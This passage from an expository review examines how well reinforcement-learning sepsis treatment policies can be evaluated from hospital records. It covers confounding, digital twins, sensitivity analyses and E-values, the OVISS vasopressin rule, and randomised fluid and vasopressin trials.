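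When trained on the original records, both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. When trained on four-hour bins, all three kinds of policy did worse than the clinician, and up to 60 per cent worse than policies trained on the original records. Two-hour bins reduced performance less, but no policy trained on them beat the clinician.

Interpolated records led to poor policies for a different reason. A policy trained to make a decision every 10 minutes may choose a dose that is safe for 10 minutes but harmful if continued for two hours. Even when the policies could act every 10 minutes, they did worse than expected. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors built up over the larger number of decisions.

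Frost and colleagues also estimated each policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation, the regression method described in the previous section. For the two Q-learning methods, the estimates were reasonably accurate with the original and interpolated records, but with binned records they were 1.5 to 3 times what the policies achieved in the simulator. These estimates were for the starting conditions of test patients the policies had never treated, so using new patients did not prevent the error. The evaluation model had learned from the same distorted records as the policies, and it also gave high ratings to doses that only appeared to work.

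The accurate estimates show that off-policy evaluation can work when the records include what the decision-maker responded to. The researchers knew that the original records met this condition, because the simulated clinician based its decisions on glucose, insulin, food and the time of day, all of which were recorded.

How much binning harms policies for real patients is still unknown. Frost and colleagues note that their simulator has few variables, so losing any one of them may matter more than it would in a hospital. Their simulated clinician also acted at random times, whereas doctors tend to act when a patient gets worse. The finding that events appear in reversed order comes from real records in MIMIC-IV, but the 60 per cent loss and the inflated estimates come from virtual patients with diabetes, and the harm to sepsis policies could be larger or smaller.

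### Simulators built from hospital records

The experiments above work because the simulator's rules do not come from the records under test. Some researchers instead fit a simulator to hospital records and use it to choose or test policies. They often call such a simulator a digital twin, meaning a model that is supposed to respond to treatment as the real patient would.

In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a digital twin from the records of 36,930 intensive care patients at eight American hospitals. They turned each patient's history into a sequence of events, such as a heart rate or a dose of a drug, and trained a model to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. To simulate a treatment, they insert it into the sequence and the model predicts the events that follow. A planning program tries several treatments on the twin, picks the one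 with the best predicted result, and repeats this as new data arrive.

The twin learns what usually happened to patients who received a treatment, which can differ from what would happen if everyone received it. Let u be a hidden characteristic, such as the uncharted sign in World B. Among patients in the same recorded state, a twin that fits the records perfectly predicts the risk of death under treatment a as

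Σᵤ P(u | a) P(death | a, u),

but the risk if everyone received a is

Σᵤ P(u) P(death | a, u).

The first formula uses the share with the sign among patients whom doctors gave treatment a, while the second uses the share among all patients. In World B, 20 per cent of patients who went without the drug had the sign, compared with 50 per cent of all patients in the leaf. The twin would therefore predict a mortality without the drug of 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30 per cent, instead of the true 45 per cent.

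The twin might still forecast new patients' outcomes very accurately as long as the same doctors kept treating patients the same way. Its predictions would fail only when a hospital changed who received the drug, which is what a new policy does.

Pickard and colleagues tested how their twin responds to treatment by inserting 1 to 20 doses of a drug into the records of severely ill patients. The table gives some of the death rates the twin predicted.

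| Inserted doses | Steroids | Vasopressors | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 49% | 44% |
| 4 | 41% | 58% | 44% |
| 10 | 37% | 73% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 52% | 50% |

They present the results as evidence that the twin distinguishes between drugs, which it does. But confounding by indication would also produce the rise in predicted deaths with up to 10 doses of vasopressors. The fall from 38 to 12 per cent with steroids would be an enormous benefit for a treatment whose proper use is still disputed after more than 60 randomised trials. Patients who received many doses may have done better partly because they had to live long enough to receive them. Sequences with 20 doses may also be so unusual that the model's predictions for them are little better than guesses.

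In the twin, the planning program did better than a Q-network. But the program also used the twin to choose its treatments, so it might only have learned to exploit the twin's errors. Pickard and colleagues therefore chose treatments with an early version of the twin, saved 40 per cent of the way through training, and scored them with a later version. The program still did better than clinicians' recorded care, and the researchers conclude that it was not merely exploiting a shared model.

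This test can detect a policy that exploits quirks of one version, but both versions learned from the same records and would share any confounding in them. Pickard and colleagues also treat agreement between the twin and importance sampling as stronger evidence than either alone. That is reasonable for errors that affect only one method, but a hidden confounder can bias both in the same direction. The researchers acknowledge that their data are confounded by the reasons for treatment and that the twin's predictions may be unreliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

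### Testing a simulator against records

A simulator built from the equations of human physiology does not have to learn from doctors' choices, so it can avoid this problem, but it can be wrong in other ways. Pulse, an open-source simulator of this kind, models the heart, lungs and other systems as connected compartments. Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*, ran it 1,280 times with different patients and settings for mechanical ventilation. Only 663 runs passed all their checks for problems such as impossible values or results that never settled. Many of the others failed only because their results never settled, and 1,134 runs neither crashed nor produced impossible values. Nanini and colleagues caution that their checks do not validate the simulator against real patients.

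Checking a simulator against real patients raises the same problem as evaluating a policy. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) call a simulator, or "digital twin", correct if, for every course of treatment, its outcomes have the same distribution as real outcomes would if every patient received that treatment. They prove that even unlimited records of ordinary care are not enough to establish this without further assumptions, unless every patient received the treatment in question.

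Records can still show that a twin is wrong. In the leaf, mortality without the drug must be between 15 and 65 per cent, however strong the confounding, so the records would rule out a twin that predicts 70 per cent. They would not rule out a prediction of 30 or 45 per cent, although at most one of these can be right.

Cornish and colleagues extended these limits to several treatment decisions in a row and used them to test Pulse on 11,094 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. In 1,442 tests, they compared its predictions for the first four hours of intensive care with the range consistent with the records. Pulse failed at least one test for each of 10 bodily measurements. For example, its predictions were too low for blood chloride and too high for blood sodium. It failed only 2 of 154 tests on systolic blood pressure, but this is weak evidence that those predictions are accurate, because an inaccurate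 prediction can still fall within a wide range.

Cornish and colleagues found that a simpler check, comparing the twin's output directly with the outcomes of patients who received the same treatments, can be misleading. In one of two comparisons of blood bicarbonate, Pulse's predictions were close to the recorded values but fell outside the possible range. In the other, they were further from the recorded values but could still have been correct.

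In World B, too, a researcher who chose the twin that best matched the records would reject the correct twin and keep one that reproduced the confounding.

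## How much hidden confounding would overturn a result

Records alone cannot rule out World B, but a sensitivity analysis can use them to calculate how strong a hidden confounder must be to change a conclusion. In World B, doctors gave the drug to 80 per cent of patients with an uncharted sign and 20 per cent of those without it. Doctors who know the ward may find it hard to believe that a sign with so much influence on treatment never reached the chart. When a critic claims that hidden confounding explains a result, a sensitivity analysis is the best reply that records alone allow, because it replaces the almost certainly false assumption that there is no hidden confounder with a number that doctors can debate.

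Namkoong and colleagues cite a 1959 paper on smoking and lung cancer by Jerome Cornfield and others as an early example of this approach. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and some critics suggested that a hidden trait caused both the smoking and the cancer. Cornfield and his co-authors showed that such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the difference, and nobody could name one. The apparent effects of treatment policies in intensive care are much smaller, so much weaker confounders can explain them.

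### A limit on the odds of treatment

The marginal sensitivity model, which Kallus and Zhou use, limits how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of treatment. The odds are the probability of receiving a treatment divided by the probability of not receiving it, so a probability of 80 per cent means odds of 4. For a patient with recorded characteristics x and hidden factor u, the model requires

1/Λ ≤ odds(a | x, u) / odds(a | x) ≤ Λ.

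The hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Λ. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. World B requires a Λ of at least 4, because the odds of treatment were 1 for the leaf as a whole but 4 for patients with the sign and 1/4 for those without it.

In the leaf, 500 of 1,000 patients went without the drug and 150 of them died. With a limit of Λ, each patient's true probability of going without it lies between 1/(1 + Λ) and Λ/(1 + Λ). Importance sampling weights a patient by 1 divided by that probability, so the correct weight lies between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ, and an analyst who ignores confounding uses 2. Withholding the drug looks worst if all 150 patients who died should have had the largest weight. Mortality if nobody received the drug would then be

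0.15(1 + Λ).

Giving the drug looks best if the 200 treated patients who died should all have had the smallest weight, which makes mortality if everyone received it

0.20(1 + 1/Λ).

The two mortality rates are equal when Λ = 0.20/0.15 = 4/3, and both are then 35 per cent, the same as under current care. So if a hidden factor shifts the odds of treatment by a third, we can no longer conclude that withholding the drug saves lives.

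| Limit Λ | Mortality if the drug is withheld | Mortality if everyone receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounder) | 30% | 40% |
| 1.1 | 28.6 to 31.5% | 38.2 to 42.0% |
| 4/3 | 26.3 to 35.0% | 35.0 to 46.7% |
| 2 | 22.5 to 45.0% | 30.0 to 55.0% |
| 4 (as in World B) | 18.8 to 56.3% | 25.0 to 62.5% |
| No limit | 15 to 65% | 20 to 70% |

For larger values of Λ, the upper ends in the table are lower than the simple formula would give, because the weights must still average 2. The last row repeats Manski's ranges.

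These figures ignore sampling error. The ratio of the two death rates, 40/30, has a 95 per cent confidence interval that starts at about 1.12. If the true ratio were that low, a 12 per cent shift in the odds would be enough to overturn the result.

Hidden confounding with a Λ of only 4/3 could cancel the result, but the scenario required is unusual. Half the patients have a hidden sign. Doctors give the drug to 57 per cent of patients with the sign and 43 per cent of those without it, which they might easily do without noticing. But 70 per cent of patients with the sign die, whether or not they receive the drug, and no patient without it dies. Hardly anything a doctor can see at the bedside predicts death that well. The model limits how strongly the hidden factor affects treatment, but not how well it predicts the outcome. A more realistic confounder would have to influence treatment more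 strongly to cancel the result.

### When doctors decide again and again

A sepsis policy makes many decisions, and small amounts of confounding can add up across them. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which the treatment has no effect. Half the patients will do well and half badly regardless, but at each decision doctors are slightly more likely to treat those who will do well.

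Suppose the drug has no effect and, as in the example above, the favoured half of patients have a 57 per cent chance of receiving it at each decision, while the other half have a 43 per cent chance. After one decision, 57 per cent of treated patients do well. After 12, patients who received the drug every time are about 32 times as likely to come from the favoured half as from the other half, since the ratio is (4/3)¹². About 97 per cent of them do well, compared with 3 per cent of those who never received it.

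The same multiplication widens the bounds. In the leaf, a Λ of 4/3 means that the true value of a weight calculated as 2 could be anywhere from 1.75 to 2.33. The true product of 12 such weights could then be anywhere from about a fifth of the calculated product to about six times it. Kallus and Zhou warn that an analyst who allows for everything that could happen over many decisions may have to be "exponentially conservative". The bounds are then valid but too wide to be useful.

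Researchers have found three ways to narrow them, each of which assumes something about how the confounder behaves over time.

Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden confounding affects only one decision, and that the analyst knows which. They suggest that in sepsis this may be the decision to give antibiotics on arrival, after which trained staff follow protocols based on charted measurements. They limit confounding with a slightly different number, Γ, which compares two patients with the same records but different hidden factors. The same confounder usually has a larger Γ than Λ. In World B, for example, Λ is 4 and Γ is 16.

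They tested the method in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, comparing a policy that gives antibiotics at the first step with an otherwise identical policy that does not. Giving antibiotics was truly better, but the simulated doctors also gave them more often to patients who were about to improve. In the harder test, these patients received antibiotics with a probability of 69 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the others, a Γ of 5. Standard off-policy evaluation would exaggerate the benefit of antibiotics here, so they checked whether the sensitivity analysis could still establish that antibiotics helped.

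A crude method multiplies the weights of patients with bad outcomes by Γ and divides the weights of patients with good outcomes by Γ. It could confirm that antibiotics were better only up to a Γ of 1.75, far below the true value. Namkoong and colleagues' method also requires the possible corrections to be consistent with one another, much as the weights in the leaf had to average 2, and it could confirm the benefit up to a Γ of 5.6.

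A sensitivity analysis can therefore support a true conclusion despite substantial confounding. But the margin between 5 and 5.6 is narrow, and the researchers knew the true value was 5 only because they had set it. They also built the simulation, which ran for at most five steps, so that only one decision was confounded. A single confounded decision is plausible for antibiotics on arrival but much less so for vasopressors, which doctors adjust for days while looking at the patient. The mathematics becomes much harder if even two to five decisions are confounded, and Namkoong and colleagues leave that case open.

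Kallus and Zhou let the hidden factor influence every decision but assume that past treatments do not change it. A patient's social circumstances would meet this assumption, as would a factor that arises afresh at each step. Pallor would violate it if a vasopressor restored the patient's colour. In a small invented example, the decision-maker chose an action with a probability of 25 or 75 per cent depending on a hidden factor, although the probability appeared to be 50 per cent in the records. This corresponds to a Λ of 3. When Kallus and Zhou set the limit to 3, their bounds contained the policy's true value in every version they tried. They recommend using such bounds to decide whether to collect more data or run a randomised trial, not as a substitute for either.

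Alvarez and Ferrando (2026) limit how long a hidden confounder lasts but not how strong it is. It can influence one treatment and the patient's next recorded state to any degree, but then it disappears. They prove that their bounds are sharp, meaning that each end of the range is the true value in some world consistent with the records and the assumptions, so an analyst would need further assumptions to justify a narrower range.

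One of their invented examples shows how such bounds can change a recommendation. Patients have a low, medium or high level of a biomarker, and doctors choose between standard and intensive treatment. For patients at the medium level, the ordinary estimate favours standard treatment, by 0.68 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, however, standard treatment scores 0.48 and intensive treatment 0.55, so a cautious planner would choose intensive treatment. The order reverses because only 30 per cent of these patients received standard treatment, so its true score could be further below the estimate. A planner who prepares for the worst case will therefore tend to favour whatever doctors already do most often, even if the alternative is better.

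Alvarez and Ferrando point to Tan's 2025 method for hidden factors that persist, such as frailty, but the analyst must choose a limit on the factors' strength for every period.

### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

The invented trees in an earlier section differed on whether to add vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.15 or 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tried to determine from patient records when to start it. The study, OVISS, covered 14,453 patients with septic shock at 232 American hospitals. The researchers used reinforcement learning on records from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to learn a rule for deciding every hour whether to start vasopressin. They tested the rule on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere.

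The table compares the rule with what doctors did in the patients from elsewhere. Apart from the first row, the figures are medians at the time the rule would have started vasopressin or the doctors did start it.

| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score (SOFA) | 9 | 7 |
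| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The full rule is too complex to read like a short decision tree, but its main recommendation, to start vasopressin in far more patients and at a lower dose of norepinephrine, is easy to follow.

The rule earned a higher reward than doctors did under weighted importance sampling. Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared deaths by whether a patient's care matched the rule in each hour, adjusting for recorded characteristics that changed over time. The odds of death were lower when care matched (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40 per cent of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower that to about 35 per cent, which is a very large benefit for changing when an existing drug is given.

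Few patients received vasopressin when the rule would have started it. The rule recommended the drug for 8,884 patients, and doctors gave it at some point to 2,362 of them. Of those 2,362, 338 (14 per cent) got it in the same hour the rule would have started it, which is under 4 per cent of the 8,884. In many of the hours when doctors and the rule agreed, probably neither started anything. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a website that reviews critical care research, adds that a rule so different from practice produces some very large weights. The researchers capped these weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it.

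### The E-value

Clinical researchers often summarise sensitivity to confounding with the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It is the minimum strength that a hidden factor's links with treatment and outcome would both need to explain away a result, assuming the two links are equally strong. The marginal sensitivity model, by contrast, limits only the link with treatment.

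Suppose that a treatment has no effect. Let R₁ be how many times as common the hidden factor is in one treatment group as in the other, and R₂ how many times it multiplies the risk of death. The largest risk ratio that the factor could create between the groups is

R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1).

Setting R₁ and R₂ both equal to E, and this expression equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR. The solution is

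E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst first takes its reciprocal. In the leaf, the risk ratio is 4/3 and the E-value is exactly 2. A hidden sign that is twice as common among treated patients and doubles the risk of death could therefore explain the whole difference. This threshold is higher than the Λ threshold of 4/3 for the same data because the sign predicts death perfectly in the unusual scenario where Λ is 4/3.

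OVISS reported an odds ratio, which exaggerates the risk ratio when deaths are common. A standard approximation is to take the square root, so 0.81 becomes a risk ratio of 0.90. Dividing 1 by this gives 1.11, and

1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46,

which is the E-value that Kalimouttou and colleagues report. The same calculation for the upper confidence limit, 0.91, gives 1.27. A confounder of that strength would be enough to make the result no longer statistically significant. For comparison, the ninefold risk in smokers has an E-value of about 17.5.

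Kalimouttou and colleagues write that, to overturn the result, a confounder would have to increase both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by more than 45 per cent. The size is right, but the direction is wrong, because a factor that increased both would hide a benefit. To create a false benefit, a confounder must either be more common in patients whose care matched the rule and lower the risk of death, or be less common in those patients and raise the risk.

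Factors this strong are not rare in septic shock. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes a study by Sacha and colleagues (2025) in which patients on 28 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute when they started vasopressin had nearly twice the odds of death of those on 9. OVISS recorded the norepinephrine dose and adjusted for it, but did not record the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, for example by draining an abscess. The Bottom Line lists other information that doctors use and the model lacked, such as heart ultrasound, changes within the hour, and how quickly colour returns to the skin after pressure.

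Decisions to stop treatment could be another hidden confounder. The rule recommends vasopressin for almost everyone, so care departs from the rule when a family chooses comfort care and the doctor does not start the drug. These patients usually die. The Bottom Line lists only two exclusions among adults with septic shock, missing laboratory values and repeat episodes, so these patients may have remained in the data.

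A small share of comfort-care patients could make the rule look beneficial even if vasopressin had no effect. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 90 per cent of comfort-care patients die and 38 per cent of the others. If comfort-care patients make up 2 per cent of the group whose care matched the rule and 12 per cent of the other group, mortality is 39.0 per cent in the first group and 44.2 per cent in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 0.81. This confounder's associations with treatment and with death are both much stronger than the E-value, as they must be when it affects so few people, but such a confounder is plausible.

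### Negative controls and other checks

Researchers can also look for signs of confounding with a negative control, an outcome or treatment for which they expect no effect. If the analysis shows an effect anyway, something is wrong with the analysis.

As a negative control, Kalimouttou and colleagues first replaced death with whether a death fell in an odd or even time block. Care that matched the rule was not clearly associated with this outcome (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). But a negative control can reveal a confounder only if the confounder affects it. Sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd blocks than in even ones, so the analysis would have passed this check even if severity had badly confounded the main result.

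The second control replaced the learned rule with an arbitrary one that starts vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock begins. Care that matched this rule was not clearly associated with mortality either (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This is a better check because severity could influence which patients match. But if earlier vasopressin saves lives, a rule that starts it at two hours should probably show some benefit. The result is therefore reassuring about confounding only if the benefit depends on choosing the right moment for each patient.

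The study also tested three readable rules for starting vasopressin. One starts it when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, another when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7, and the third when blood pressure is still below 65 mm Hg more than 12 hours after shock began. Care that matched these rules was associated with significantly higher odds of death. The rules may be worse because they wait too long. But all three start the drug only in very ill patients, so severity that the adjustment missed could also make the rules look harmful.

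The main result also depended on choices within the analysis. In the reward, death subtracted 20 points, each hour survived added 1, and improvements in organ function, blood pressure, lactate and norepinephrine dose added between 1 and 3. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours can score the same as one who dies after 44. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the components equally or used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. Reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, which gives later rewards less weight, moved the odds ratio to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). Adjusting for differences between hospitals and units in the Pittsburgh data gave 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01).

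Most of these estimates still point towards a benefit, but smaller or noisier analyses often lose significance. If a confidence interval includes 1, its E-value is 1, so no confounder is needed to explain the result. The published figure of 1.46 comes from one version of the analysis. An E-value also doesn't account for errors other than confounding, including the bias from the reward that Rhee found.

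### Other estimates from records

Several other teams have used patient records to study whether earlier vasopressin saves lives. In *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients*, White, Costa-Pinto and colleagues (2025) used target trial emulation, which analyses records according to the protocol of a specified randomised trial. They used the g-formula to estimate what would have happened to 3,105 patients if all or none had received vasopressin within six hours. Estimated 30-day mortality in intensive care was 18.45 per cent with early vasopressin and 19.34 per cent without it, a relative risk of 0.95. If that is right, early vasopressin would save about one patient in 112.

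*Timing of adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients and hospital mortality* (White, Costa-Pinto and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by much the same Australian group, gave a larger estimate. An opinion article in ICU Management & Practice (2025) that reviews this research reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.69 for patients who received vasopressin within six hours.

*Timing of Vasopressin Initiation and In-Hospital Mortality in Norepinephrine-Defined Shock*, a 2026 preprint, is another target trial emulation. It compares patients who started vasopressin in the first 6 hours with those who started between 6 and 24 hours. Its odds ratios are 0.69 in MIMIC-IV and 0.81 in eICU, a database from 208 American hospitals.

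The table adds E-values, calculated as they were for OVISS. The figure in brackets is the E-value for the confidence limit closest to no effect.

| Study | Comparison | Estimate (95% interval) | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalimouttou and colleagues | Care matched the rule or not | Odds ratio 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) | 1.46 (1.27) |
| White and colleagues, 2025 | Vasopressin within 6 hours or not at all | Relative risk 0.95 (0.93 to 0.98) | 1.29 (1.16) |
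| White and colleagues, 2024 | Within 6 hours or later | Odds ratio 0.69 (0.57 to 0.83) | 1.70 (1.43) |
| 2026 preprint, MIMIC-IV | Within 6 hours or at 6 to 24 hours | Odds ratio 0.69 (0.61 to 0.79) | 1.70 (1.50) |
| 2026 preprint, eICU | Within 6 hours or at 6 to 24 hours | Odds ratio 0.81 (0.69 to 0.93) | 1.46 (1.23) |

The preprint has the highest E-value for a confidence limit, but it also has a problem that E-values don't measure. It includes only patients who received vasopressin within 24 hours, whereas a doctor deciding whether to wait does not know if the patient will need the drug later. Suppose doctors wait with 100 patients. Sixty recover their blood pressure on norepinephrine alone, and 10 per cent of them die. The other 40 get worse and receive vasopressin, and half of them die. Mortality after waiting is 26 per cent, but an analysis restricted to patients who received vasopressin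 would put it at 50 per cent. Leaving out the patients who never needed vasopressin makes early treatment look better than it is. The preprint adjusts carefully for measurements from the first six hours, but this cannot correct for patients who are missing from the data.

Sacha and colleagues analysed 1,409 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU, and published summaries of their study disagree about the main result. According to Rimawi, the time from shock onset to vasopressin was not significantly associated with mortality after adjustment for severity. ICU Management & Practice reports that each hour of delay raised the risk of death by 3 per cent. It also reports that the study's associations held after extensive adjustment, so the two accounts cannot be reconciled by treating the 3 per cent as a figure from before the adjustment for severity. Until someone settles the discrepancy, the study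 is not good evidence for either side on timing.

The summaries agree that patients who started vasopressin while on higher doses of norepinephrine died more often, but they interpret this differently. ICU Management & Practice concludes that vasopressin works best when doctors start it while the norepinephrine dose is low. Rimawi concludes that a high norepinephrine dose is a sign of a sicker patient, who would be more likely to die no matter when doctors started vasopressin. The association fits both interpretations, so it is weak evidence for a rule about when to start vasopressin.

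### Why agreement adds so little

ICU Management & Practice argues that the OVISS rule's agreement with the other observational findings validates both the direction and the size of the effect. Agreement would be strong evidence if the studies were likely to go wrong for different reasons, but many of them use the same patients. OVISS, the 2026 preprint, Sacha and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all draw on MIMIC-IV and eICU. *Timing of vasopressin initiation and mortality in patients with septic shock* (Xu, Cai and Zheng, 2023) also used MIMIC.

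The Australian data come from different patients, but doctors in Queensland and Boston may respond to the same signs that are not recorded in the chart. If so, the studies share a bias, and combining them would not cancel it out.

Suppose a study has a 90 per cent chance of finding a benefit if early vasopressin helps, and a 50 per cent chance if it does not. One positive study multiplies the odds that it helps by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Four positive studies with independent errors multiply the odds by 1.8⁴, or about 10.5, which raises the probability that it helps from 50 to 91 per cent. But if the same confounder decides the result of all four, so that they are right or wrong together, they provide only as much evidence as one study, and the probability rises only to 64 per cent.

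The real studies fall somewhere between these extremes. They adjust for different variables in different ways, so their agreement makes some errors less likely, such as a mistake in one team's code, but it does much less to rule out a cause that none of the charts records. The 2026 systematic review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* covers the related question of whether to start vasopressors before giving all the planned fluid, and attributes conflicting observational results mainly to confounding by severity and inconsistent definitions.

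Evidence from outside these databases can help more. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading AI studies, uses OVISS to illustrate a "gut check" against earlier research. It finds the benefit larger than that research would suggest and advises caution, though it notes some support for the idea that timing matters. The trial described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* tests the timing question directly by randomising hospitals in Utah and Idaho to a lower or higher threshold for starting vasopressin.

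### How strong the real confounder is

A threshold given by Λ or an E-value supports a result only if the real confounder is weaker than that threshold. Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing a plausible limit with the doctors who made the decisions. An analyst can also remove a recorded variable such as lactate, see how much the odds of treatment shift, and ask whether anything unrecorded could matter as much. This gives a sense of scale, but lactate is recorded partly because it is known to matter, and an unrecorded sign could still matter more.

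The records fit World A, where the real Λ is 1, exactly as well as World B, where it is 4, so we can't determine from them which value is correct. The E-value doesn't measure the actual confounding either, because it is calculated from the estimate alone. Any study with an odds ratio of 0.81 and a similar death rate has an E-value of 1.46, whether it adjusted for two variables or two hundred, and even if it was a perfectly randomised trial.

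## What randomised trials found when rules were tested

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so researchers don't have to guess how strong a hidden confounder is. They have now run such trials of several strategies that looked promising in the records of sepsis patients.

### How random assignment breaks the link

World B, in which half of 1,000 patients have an uncharted sign of severe illness, shows how this works.

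1. In the records, 80 per cent of treated patients had the sign, compared with 20 per cent of untreated patients.
2. In a trial, a computer picks 500 of the 1,000 patients at random to receive the drug. It has no information about the sign, so on average 250 patients in each group have it.
3. The sign still predicts death, but it is now about equally common in both groups, so it no longer makes the drug look harmful.
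4. Chance rarely divides patients exactly evenly. In about 95 of 100 such trials, between 47 and 53 per cent of each group would have the sign. The confidence interval allows for this imbalance, which tends to be smaller in larger trials.

In the notation used earlier for digital twins, random assignment makes P(u | a) equal to P(u) on average for every hidden characteristic u, including those nobody has thought of. Differences between patients therefore cause only sampling error.

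A trial can also randomise patients to a whole policy, such as following a decision tree for their entire stay or receiving current care. The average outcome in each group then estimates the value of that group's policy. This estimate requires no ignorability assumption about later doses, because they are part of the randomly assigned policy.

### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

Doctors treating early septic shock can give plenty of fluid before starting vasopressors, or give less fluid and start vasopressors sooner. *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports that observational studies had suggested the second approach might be better. The AI Clinician also recommended less fluid and more vasopressor on average than doctors gave. But sicker patients tend to receive more fluid, which could make fluid look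 harmful even if it is not.

Shapiro and colleagues tested the two approaches in CLOVERS, a trial of 1,563 patients at 60 American centres. In ARISE FLUIDS, published in June 2026, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues randomised 1,000 patients in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland and analysed 963 of them. In both trials, doctors followed the assigned strategy for up to 24 hours.

| | CLOVERS, less fluid | CLOVERS, more fluid | ARISE FLUIDS, less fluid | ARISE FLUIDS, more fluid |
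|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 782 | 781 | 481 | 482 |
| Median fluid over 24 hours (ml) | 1,267 | 3,400 | 1,140 | 2,248 |
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 59% | 37% | 87% | 68% |
| Died by day 90 | 22.4% | 21.9% | 16.4% | 14.4% |

The main outcome in CLOVERS was death within 90 days, before the patient had returned home. This happened to 14.0 per cent of patients who received less fluid and 14.9 per cent of those who received more, a difference of −0.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −4.4 to 2.6). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 15 to 10.5 per cent, but stopped it early on the advice of its monitoring board because it was unlikely to show a difference.

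The main outcome in ARISE FLUIDS was the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital in the first 90. The median was 76 in both groups, with a difference of 0.0 days (interval −2.7 to 2.7). Fluid on the lungs was less common with early vasopressors, at 0.6 per cent against 5.0 per cent. Peake and colleagues note that reporting bias may explain part of this gap, since treating staff knew which strategy each patient was receiving.

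In a simple pooling of the two trials, 90-day mortality was about 1.2 percentage points higher with less fluid (interval −1.9 to +4.3). If giving everyone less fluid and earlier vasopressors does save lives, it therefore probably prevents no more than about two deaths per 100 patients.

These trials tested an average strategy rather than an individualised policy. Doctors could respond to a patient's blood pressure and lactate, but the protocols were not designed to identify which patients would do better with each approach. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* describes a shift in medical opinion towards that question.

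An individualised policy could help even if neither strategy is better on average. Suppose half of patients have a 13 per cent risk of death with less fluid and 17 per cent with more, and the risks are reversed for the other half. A trial would find 15 per cent mortality under both strategies. A policy that gave every patient the better strategy would lower it to 13 per cent.

*Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors* (2026), a statement from MRINZ, the research institute that managed the New Zealand part of ARISE FLUIDS, quotes one of its leaders as saying that doctors can use either approach, depending on the patient. The result is compatible with that advice but does not show that doctors can tell which patients need which approach.

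The trial data could help answer this question because each CLOVERS patient had a one-in-two chance of each strategy. To estimate the value of a policy that chooses between the strategies, an analyst could give a weight of 2 to patients whose assigned strategy matched the policy's choice. This is importance sampling with known probabilities, so hidden confounding cannot bias it. But only about 780 patients would match, and the estimated mortality would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is too wide to detect the two-point gain in the example.

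### When to add vasopressin

Studies of patient records suggested that adding vasopressin early saves lives, and OVISS estimated an odds ratio for death of 0.81. But according to *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors*, no randomised trial that compared adding vasopressin with using norepinephrine alone found a survival benefit.

VASST, the largest of the early trials, reported in 2008 on 778 patients already receiving norepinephrine. After 28 days, 35.4 per cent of those given vasopressin had died, compared with 39.3 per cent of those given more norepinephrine, a difference that chance could easily explain. VANISH, a British trial published in 2016, gave vasopressin earlier, as the first vasopressor. Among its 409 patients, mortality was 30.9 per cent with vasopressin and 27.5 per cent with norepinephrine, again no clear difference.

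VASST contained a hint that timing matters. Among patients on less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute when they entered the trial, a subgroup the researchers had defined in advance, 26.5 per cent died with vasopressin and 35.7 per cent without it (p = 0.05). Among patients on higher doses, the figures were 44.0 and 42.5 per cent. But the drug's effect did not differ significantly between the two subgroups (p = 0.10), so the pattern needed testing in another trial before anyone acted on it.

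A South Korean team later pooled five randomised trials and ten observational studies of early vasopressin. The observational studies linked it to lower mortality. The trials found no significant fall in mortality, although fewer patients needed kidney replacement therapy.

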